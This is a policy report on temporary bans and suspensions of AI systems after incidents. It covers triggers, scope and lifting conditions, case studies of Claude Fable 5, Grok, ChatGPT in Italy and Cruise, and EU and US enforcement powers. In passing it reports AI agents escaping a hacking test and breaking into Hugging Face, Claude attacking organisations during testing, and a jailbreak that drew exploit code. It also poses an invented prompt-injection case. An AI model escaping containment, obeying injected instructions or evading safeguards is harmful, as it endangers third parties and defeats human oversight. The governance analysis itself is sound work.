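# Designing Temporary Deployment Bans for Classes of AI Systems After an Incident

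## What a post-incident deployment moratorium is

A post-incident deployment moratorium is a temporary halt to offering or using a whole class of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A government, or a group of companies acting together, imposes it after one system in the class has caused serious harm or come close to it, and keeps it in place until people understand the danger or fix it. Aviation regulators do the same when they ground every aircraft of one type after a crash. The practice is new for AI, and few rules cover it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

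### Incidents, classes and kinds of halt

In this report, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused serious harm or came close enough to show that it could. Official definitions are often narrower. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" only for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* likewise limits "serious incident" to harm that has already happened, such as a death, serious damage to property or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The wider definition suits a moratorium better because a near miss can expose the same fault as a disaster and leaves more time to act on it.

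Even a wide definition leaves hard cases. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act through software tools instead of only producing text) escaped from an internal test of their hacking abilities, and 700 of them broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill that has not become law, covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Lawyers could argue either way about whether that includes a break-in that began inside a test and ended on another company's machines.

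A class is a set of AI systems or uses that share a capability, a component, a degree of autonomy or a purpose. For example, "agents with open access to the internet" is a class defined by autonomy. Each system belongs to many classes, so an incident alone does not show which class to halt.

A suspension is a temporary halt to offering or using one or more AI systems. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of one robotaxi company, Cruise, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A moratorium is a suspension that covers every system in a class, including those of companies that had no incident. The clearest model is the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. After a Lion Air plane and an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred American airlines from flying the type, even though none of theirs had crashed. The Kill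 Switch bill would allow suspensions but not moratoria, because the Secretary of Homeland Security could give orders only to the company whose system was involved in the incident.

A recall removes or repairs a product that users already have. When the US road-safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature in December 2023, the company issued a software update adding driver-monitoring alerts and restrictions, and as Perez notes, every affected car stayed on the road. A restriction limits some users, functions or uses and leaves the rest of the system available. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early framework for AI developers, describes a hypothetical case in which a company learns that people are using its model to destabilize a small country's government. The company cuts the number of prompts customers may send per hour, with exceptions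 for users such as emergency services.

Writers on AI use these terms loosely, so readers of the primary documents have to work out which measure is meant. *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026) demands the removal of a whole class of systems until companies can fix them, which is a moratorium. Anthropic also wrote of "recalling" a model in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), but this was a suspension, in which a government order led the company to switch off its model Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. O'Brien and colleagues use "moratorium" for a single developer keeping its own model offline until independent reviewers approve its return. The difference can also matter in law, because the EU AI Act's definition of a recall includes "disabling the use" of a system, so a European recall order could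 have the same effect as a suspension.

### What can be switched off

A trained model is a large file of numbers called parameters or weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the file on machines it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file for anyone to download.

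Most of what an order can achieve depends on whether it applies to a hosted model or a downloaded copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the powers of a host: to monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The host has none of these powers over a downloaded copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

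An order against open-weight models still has some effect. A government can tell the developer to take down the file and tell commercial services to stop running it, and Casper and colleagues accept that ending service makes a model much less accessible. But nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. Nobody can count those copies either, because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes, developers have no central point from which to observe how people use, adapt or pass on a downloaded model. A moratorium on an open-weight class therefore binds mainly the businesses that a regulator can find, and a person who downloaded the model to misuse it is the least likely to comply. O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their framework because they judged its measures "largely unenforceable" for them.

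A developer that hosts its own model may still be unable to shut off all access by itself, because developers also sell access through cloud companies and some partners hold the weights themselves. An order has to cover all of these companies, or the developer needs contracts that let it cut them off.

Thousands of products can also rely on one model. A bank's customer-service assistant and a hospital's note-taking tool may send their requests to the same model under different brand names. The EU AI Act calls the firms that build such products "downstream providers". Their products inherit the model's weaknesses, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of systems built on open weights. So a regulator who halts only the product that failed may leave the same fault in others. Halting the model stops the fault in all of them, but it also stops products in which the fault could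 do no harm. O'Brien and colleagues expect that in some industries the sudden loss of a model could itself cause deaths. They observe that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before much else had come to depend on either. A model that has been on sale for a year is harder to withdraw, because more products probably depend on it.

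Developers can often change a model's safeguards without retraining the model. Many safeguards are classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. To make Fable 5's biology filter more precise, Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes.

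A designer may therefore need to halt only a particular pairing of model and safeguards. An order that names only the model will halt every pairing, including the well-guarded ones. Repairing the safeguards can take weeks where retraining might take months, though a stricter filter also blocks more harmless requests. None of this helps much with open-weight models. A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but Casper and colleagues call these filters trivial for a user to disable.

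### Deployment, training and permanent bans

A halt to deployment takes existing models off the market but lets developers keep training new ones, and it does not limit how capable those may be. The best-known call for a pause, an open letter of March 2023, instead asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The idea returned in September 2026, when *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down* (Ruwitch and Martínez, 2026) reported that the heads of the industry seemed ready to slow development after a series of security incidents involving agents. Perez replies that proposals about the pace of development do not settle how to stop a system already in operation.

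A moratorium covers a developer's own use of its systems only if the order expressly includes it. A ban on selling OpenAI's agents to customers, for example, would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents got there from an internal test.

A moratorium is temporary and rests on the belief that the class of AI systems has, or may have, a fault that somebody can find and repair. Legislators impose a permanent ban when they judge a use unacceptable in itself, as European Union law does with some uses of AI, such as manipulating people to get around their free will. If nobody can describe what a repair would look like, a moratorium has no natural end and may turn into a permanent ban that no legislature debated.

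### Four decisions that depend on each other

Whoever designs a moratorium has to settle four things:

- the trigger, which is the finding that justifies starting;
- the scope, meaning the class that must stop and any exceptions;
- the duration, including whether and how anyone may extend it;
- the lifting conditions, the stated facts or tests that end it.

A moratorium's trigger, scope, duration and lifting test should be drafted together, because a mistake in one can undermine the others. In an invented case, a shopping agent reads a web page, obeys an instruction that a criminal has hidden in the text, and sends its user's money to a stranger. The regulator halts "AI agents" for 60 days and will readmit each one when it passes a test of resistance to hidden instructions. This scope is too broad, because many agents never read text from strangers. The trigger is therefore too weak, since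 the evidence concerns only agents that read outside pages. The lifting test makes no sense for an agent that schedules warehouse shifts from a company's own records. And 60 days, perhaps enough to repair and test a few dozen shopping agents, is far too short for several thousand agents of every kind.

In 2010, after the blowout of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the order because of its scope, describing it as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" and faulting the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the order and issued a second one to the same effect, which an appeals court did not treat as contempt. The government could therefore still impose a moratorium after its first was blocked. The industry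 fared worse, as rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

### The two errors

A designer can err by halting a safe class of AI systems or by leaving a dangerous one running. Perez illustrates both errors with an escalator's stop button. In February 2026 a man lay caught in the steps of an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. He died ten days later. But pressing the button for no reason can injure everyone standing on the steps.

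Inaction is common when AI systems cause harm. Perez had two language models independently code about 1,400 reported cases of AI harm, and in about 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. That doesn't mean someone should have stopped the system in all of those cases, since some of the harms were over before anyone could act. The data also can't show whether failing to stop a dangerous system is more common than halting a safe one by mistake, because a database of harms doesn't include safe systems that regulators halted.

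Some arithmetic shows how the two pull against each other. Let *p* be the probability of a shared fault, meaning that the cause of the incident is present across the class and not only in the system that failed. Let *H* be the further harm the class would do during the period in question if the fault is shared, and *C* the cost of halting it for that period. If a halt would prevent all of that harm, it is worth imposing when

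*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / *H*.

If, for illustration, a moratorium costs $30 million and the possible harm is $300 million, the threshold is 10%. If *p* is 20% on the evidence available, a regulator who halts deployment in such cases will stop a safe class four times out of five, but will still save a net $30 million per case on average. A moratorium that turns out to have been unnecessary was therefore not necessarily a bad decision, though the companies affected will be hard to persuade of this.

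Assuming that a halt prevents all the harm is optimistic. Downloaded copies keep running, and users turn to substitutes that may also hurt people (substitution harm). Both effects lower the benefit of halting and raise the threshold. The formula also gives equal weight to a dollar of recoverable loss and a dollar of irreversible damage, though many people would want to be more cautious about irreversible damage.

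Changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better evidence or a more precisely defined class, and a regulator may have neither in the first days after an incident. The regulator can instead issue a provisional order, a short suspension based on preliminary evidence, to give investigators time to find out whether the systems share the fault. Regulators also grounded the 737 MAX before anyone had established a cause. China acted on March 11, 2019, the European regulator on March 12 and the FAA on March 13. The fault turned out to be in the design shared by all aircraft of that type, so waiting would have been a mistake.

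## How AI systems have been suspended so far

Governments have suspended AI systems several times since 2023, though never on the scale of the 737 MAX grounding. Four cases have enough public documentation to learn from: the US export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, the blocks on the chatbot Grok in three Southeast Asian countries in January 2026, Italy's order against ChatGPT in 2023, and California's suspension of Cruise later that year. In each case, regulators acted against only one company and not its competitors.

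### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he worried about the hacking skills of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

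The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived just after 5 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to harm, so this was at most a near miss.

Officials gave several reasons for the order. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps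 within a few weeks. Another official said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. A source close to the company denied this and said the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down.

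These reasons call for different remedies. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak, but it could keep out foreign intelligence services only by checking who its users were, and it could do nothing about weak security on government networks. Facing all three problems at once, the company could not know what would get its models back into use.

A month later, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the department's fullest on-the-record account. He told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce office that tests AI models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and repaired safeguards and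 agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment makes the emergency order harder to explain, although safeguards that are strong in general can still fail against one particular technique.

Anthropic's main objection was that other models could do the same things. It reported that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the single exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and wrote that they showed no jailbreak, only capabilities that defenders need (quoted in Fortune, 2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. This evidence is limited because Anthropic ran the model comparisons itself and showed Moussouris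 the findings. Officials described a much more serious problem to Fox Business. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the stronger model's full hacking abilities.

If Anthropic was right about the other models, the ability may have been harmless, in which case Fable 5 should have stayed up, or dangerous, in which case the order missed most of the problem. The order covered only Anthropic's two newest models, and Opus 4.8 stayed on sale throughout.

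The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person anywhere. This included foreign residents of the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* announced that the company would disable both models for every customer to ensure compliance. Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

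A restriction on some users thus became a worldwide suspension of a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Any order that sorts users by a feature the company can't observe will have the same effect. The suspension also reached companies that had built Fable 5 into their own tools. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such companies could lose service even if all their staff were American, and advised clients to look for systems that adopt the newest model automatically.

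The letter's requirements applied "until further notice" (News Times, 2026). After two weeks, on June 26, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The list covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government could name everyone who would use it. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on both models ended on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

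Before the suspension was lifted, Anthropic changed its safeguards and made promises to the government. It worked with officials to train a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique and shows little about how well the classifier would block others. Officials had reportedly first demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can build. The government therefore seems to have settled for less than it first asked.

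The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and passed them to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave no figure for these false alarms when it brought the model back. In September the company released an update that it expected to cut cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60% per session for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interruptions. The June classifier didn't cause all of these interruptions, because Fable 5 had launched with unusually cautious filters. Still, some of the disruption from the suspension probably lasted for two months after it ended.

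Lutnick's conditions, as listed in The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, were that Anthropic look for security risks and fix them without waiting to be asked, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about malicious activity. The company published a longer set of commitments:

- to give government testers early access to major new models and their safeguards before release;
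- to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research;
- to work with other developers toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Most of this concerns future models and has little bearing on whether Fable 5 had become safe to sell.

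Nobody outside the talks can say which of these changes ended the suspension. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" and two weeks of work with the company. These statements do not show whether the government had hardened its own systems in the meantime. The original letter does not settle the question either, because the government does not publish such letters, as Just Security noted, and the public knows the wording only from copies that reporters saw. On June 18 four members of Congress from both parties asked the department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process, according to Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

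The motive for the order is also uncertain. Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon earlier in the year over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied any connection. Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. If that report is right, the jailbreak may have triggered the order without being the main reason for it.

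A legal-technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. The company dropped the case once access returned, so the suit did not settle the question (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Anthropic has since warned prospective investors that similar orders could follow, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

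### Grok in Southeast Asia

Nobody disputed that harm had occurred in the case of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI offers on the social network X. At the start of 2026, users were getting it to produce sexualised pictures of real people, mostly women and sometimes minors, at a rate that reached thousands an hour, according to heise's *Sexual deepfakes*. Researchers cited in The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk's Grok chatbot* estimated that it had made three million sexualised images of women and children within days.

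Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia on January 11 and the Philippines on January 16. The blocks covered the whole chatbot, although the fault was in one function, image generation. xAI had already tried a narrower measure, limiting image generation to direct chats and paying customers. Many people saw this as selling the harmful function as a premium feature, which may help explain why regulators did not wait for the company's next attempt. X then announced that it would stop users from creating images of people in underwear, bikinis and similar clothing wherever such images were illegal.

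The blocks were short. The Philippines lifted its block on January 21, after five days, and Malaysia followed on January 23, after twelve. Indonesia restored access on February 1, after about three weeks.

All three governments relied heavily on xAI's assurances. In the Philippines, a cybercrime agency and a telecommunications agency led a technical review. Newsbytes.PH reported in *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* that the government used information from xAI to conclude that the company had dealt with the immediate misuse. xAI described tighter limits on prompts about real people and stricter enforcement of its rules. A cybercrime official said the reviewers had checked the safeguards and were satisfied, but the report of the decision includes no test results.

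Malaysia's regulator lifted its block on Grok two days after Malaysian officials met representatives of X, once X confirmed that it had put the required measures in place. The regulator did not specify those measures. Indonesia restored access conditionally after X sent a letter describing the steps it had taken, and could block Grok again if the violations resumed. Malaysia and the Philippines also said they would keep monitoring compliance.

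Some evidence suggests that the repair was incomplete. In the week the Philippines lifted its block, heise reported that xAI's technical barrier had not worked consistently at first. In late January, after Malaysia had also restored access, Reuters reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and their colleagues, and it still produced sexualised images in most attempts. The reporters worked from the United States and Britain, so their results don't directly show what users in the Philippines or Malaysia could do, especially if X had set stricter limits there. A regulator could have checked this by running a similar test from a local account before lifting the block.

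It is also unclear why the three governments took such different amounts of time to respond to what seems to have been much the same fix. They may have applied different standards, or X may have approached them one after another.

### ChatGPT in Italy

The Italian case is the earliest of the four and has the clearest list of conditions. On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, the Italian data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

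The bug prompted the order, but the Garante's main complaints were about how the service normally ran. It said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. It also said that ChatGPT gave out false information about people and that nothing stopped young children from using it. Fixing the bug could not have resolved any of these complaints. Several of them also applied, at least in principle, to any chatbot trained on text from the public internet.

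The order nevertheless covered only OpenAI. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, stayed available in Italy. The Garante had restricted the processing of data, and OpenAI complied by blocking all access to ChatGPT from Italy. As with Fable 5, this response went further than the wording of the order.

The order set no date for the service to return, but it gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it was doing about the problems. On April 11 the Garante set out what the company had to do:

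- publish a notice explaining how ChatGPT uses personal data, and show it to Italian users before they sign up;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead;
- let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, have false information about them corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible;
- let users and non-users object to the use of their data for training;
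- ask users their age, and submit a plan by May 31 for a proper age-verification system to be running by September 30;
- run a publicity campaign in the Italian media by May 15.

OpenAI had until April 30 to meet most of these conditions. It restored the service on April 28, about four weeks after the order, with a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about age that users had to answer before getting access. The Garante had let OpenAI finish some of the required work after the service returned, so ChatGPT could come back before an age-verification system was built. An official could also check most of the conditions easily by opening the website.

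The changes OpenAI made to get Italy's suspension of ChatGPT lifted had little to do with how the model behaved. ChatGPT went on making false statements about people, and OpenAI offered to delete them because it could not reliably correct them. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, kept investigating after the service came back, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. The company said it would appeal. The suspension thus worked as a provisional order, which the Garante lifted about 20 months before it reached its findings. It is hard to tell whether Italians were any better protected in the meantime, though economists have used the episode to study the losses the interruption caused.

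### Cruise and later robotaxi suspensions

On the night of October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, three weeks later. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said that Cruise staff showed its officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials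 from seeing it properly. The firm also found that nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging.

The suspension covered only driverless operation, so Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver at the wheel. It did not apply to Waymo, which continued to carry passengers on the same streets. Suspending only Cruise was defensible if the fault was in its software, which had misread the collision and chosen the wrong response. But another company's cars might also have driven on with someone underneath, and the DMV did not address this possibility in its announcement.

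Two days after the order, Cruise stopped driverless operations throughout the United States, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision. The DMV had not set an end date for the suspension. It gave Cruise the steps for applying for reinstatement and said it would not approve an application until the company had satisfied the DMV.

The California DMV never lifted its suspension of Cruise's driverless permits, so the temporary measure became permanent in effect, although the DMV never decided that it should. Cruise had a repair within weeks, but it was still testing with human drivers in December 2024, when its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business. It is uncertain how much the suspension contributed to that decision, because General Motors also cited the cost of building up the business and growing competition. If Cruise had told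 officials on the first day that its car had dragged a pedestrian, they might have required only a software repair.

The best-documented later robotaxi suspension was voluntary and very short. On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled at junctions and blocked traffic. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day. Waymo explained that its cars could cross a junction with dead traffic lights but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe, and that the blackout caused a sudden spike in these requests. The same weakness could affect any fleet that depends on remote staff in an emergency. Waymo was able to stop and restart quickly because it made both decisions itself, but this also meant that no outsider had to agree that the problem was over.

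### What single-company suspensions leave open

Each order named a company, so nobody had to define a class of AI systems. The cases therefore offer no evidence on how well a regulator could define a class such as "models that can find software vulnerabilities", or on how developers would argue about whether their models belonged to it. None of the cases involved AI agents acting on their own on the internet, like those that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

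The suspensions so far also appear less disruptive than a moratorium would be, because users had alternatives. Users who lost Fable 5 still had Opus 4.8, Italians could use Bing, and passengers in San Francisco could call a Waymo. A moratorium would have removed some of these alternatives. Single-company suspensions may also prevent less harm than a moratorium, since anyone who wanted a sexualised picture of a colleague could try a different image generator while Grok was unavailable.

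These suspensions ended through individual talks that would be hard to repeat for a whole class of systems. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day, and X negotiated with each government separately. A regulator facing thirty developers could not do this with all of them and would need a written test to apply to each. Only Italy published something close to such a test, and it covered OpenAI's paperwork more than its model.

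In both American cases, officials also blamed the company's conduct. They thought Anthropic had dismissed a warning and Cruise had hidden part of an accident. Distrust of one company can justify suspending its product, but not the products of competitors that did nothing wrong. A moratorium requires evidence of a shared fault, and none of these regulators published any.

An order against one company can still influence others. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that on June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the government's voluntary process. Such pressure can slow a whole industry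 without anyone defining a class of systems, setting an end date or stating the conditions for lifting it.

| Case | Trigger | Scope | Duration | What ended it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, United States, 2026 | Jailbreak found by Amazon researchers; fear of use by foreign military intelligence | Foreign nationals on paper, all users in practice | 18 days; Mythos 5 partly back after 14 | New classifier and commitments to the government | Which change persuaded officials; how serious the jailbreak was |
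| Grok, Southeast Asia, 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | The chatbot, within each country | Philippines 5 days, Malaysia 12, Indonesia about 22 | Assurances from xAI and X | Whether the repair worked locally |
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Data leak, then wider privacy complaints | Data of people in Italy on paper, the whole service there in practice | About four weeks | OpenAI met most of a published list of conditions | Whether people were better protected afterwards |
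| Cruise, California, 2023 | Car dragged a pedestrian; dispute over what Cruise disclosed | Driverless permits of one company | No end date; never lifted | Owner closed the robotaxi business | Whether full disclosure would have saved the permits |
| Waymo, San Francisco, 2025 | Cars stalled during a power cut | One company's service in one area, by its own choice | About a day | Waymo's own decision | Whether other fleets share the weakness |

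## Who can order a suspension and what the order must contain

In the cases so far, officials stopped AI systems with laws written for other purposes. Italy's Garante used data-protection law, California's DMV used its control over driverless permits, and the US Commerce Department used export controls. The European Union has had a power written for AI models since August 2026 but has not yet used it to take one off the market. Two bills in the US House of Representatives would create other powers of this kind. These newer powers all target individual companies, so a regulator who wanted a moratorium would have to issue a separate order to each company.

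### The European Union

The EU AI Act has one procedure for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, and another for the general-purpose models inside them. The procedure for systems is in the Act's *Article 79*, and it normally falls to a national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that also polices unsafe consumer goods. It has four steps:

1. The authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and checks whether the system complies with the Act.
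2. If the system does not comply, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, within 15 working days at most.
3. If the company does too little, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the system in its own country and informs the Commission and the other member states.
4. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries must take appropriate measures of their own. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the period is 30 days.

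Under this article the authority must find a breach of the Act as well as a danger. It must also tell the other countries which kind of breach it found. The Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 79* lists four kinds: a prohibited practice, a high-risk system that fails its requirements, a shortcoming in the technical standards, or a breach of the transparency rules. The high-risk requirements would be the most useful after an accident, but they do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

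The same amendments added a prohibition relevant to the Grok affair. Since December 2, 2026, no company may offer a system in the EU that foreseeably produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and lacks reasonable safeguards against doing so. Legislators regulated a whole class of image generators with a permanent rule and without a moratorium, but the rule took effect almost eleven months after Indonesia blocked Grok.

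The amendments gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, sole authority over most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and over AI built into the largest online platforms. National authorities therefore no longer make the decision for many of the best-known products. A national authority that suspects one of these systems can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Before it formally finds a breach, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings and give it access to the file. The company can end the case by offering commitments, which the Office may make binding. If the company then ignores them, the Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

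The Commission has the power over models. Under Article 93, it may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this as the Commission's most extreme measure. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers providers based outside the EU that sell there, so American and Chinese developers cannot avoid it by having no European office.

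Under Article 93, the European Commission may require safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawal is a much harsher step, but the article requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate". Judges might well demand more. The article also sets no time limit, does not oblige the Commission to explain how a model could return to the market, and has no separate emergency procedure. The Commission is likely to move slowly, because it calls technical dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves its other powers for cases where dialogue fails.

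Nobody has used Article 93 to take a model off the market, and the incidents of summer 2026 would make a difficult first case because the harm came from laboratory tests. One was OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), described the Act as "product legislation" built around placing things on the market, and saw no consensus on how the powers apply to unreleased models. The Commission replied that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement.

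Both could be right. The duty to assess risks may apply before release even if the power to withdraw a model does not. The Commission could then fine a company for a reckless test but could not use Article 93 to stop the next one. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model in question and moved to another. He suggested that regulators specify which safeguards they could demand instead, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

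The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October but had not opened a formal investigation by early December, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the request an investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Act exempts research, but the same sources thought the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk.

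### US export controls

The United States has no statute written for suspending AI models, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law for its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under that law, the department tells a company that it needs a licence to supply an item to certain countries or people, and supplying it without one is illegal. Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of these controls on a particular frontier model.

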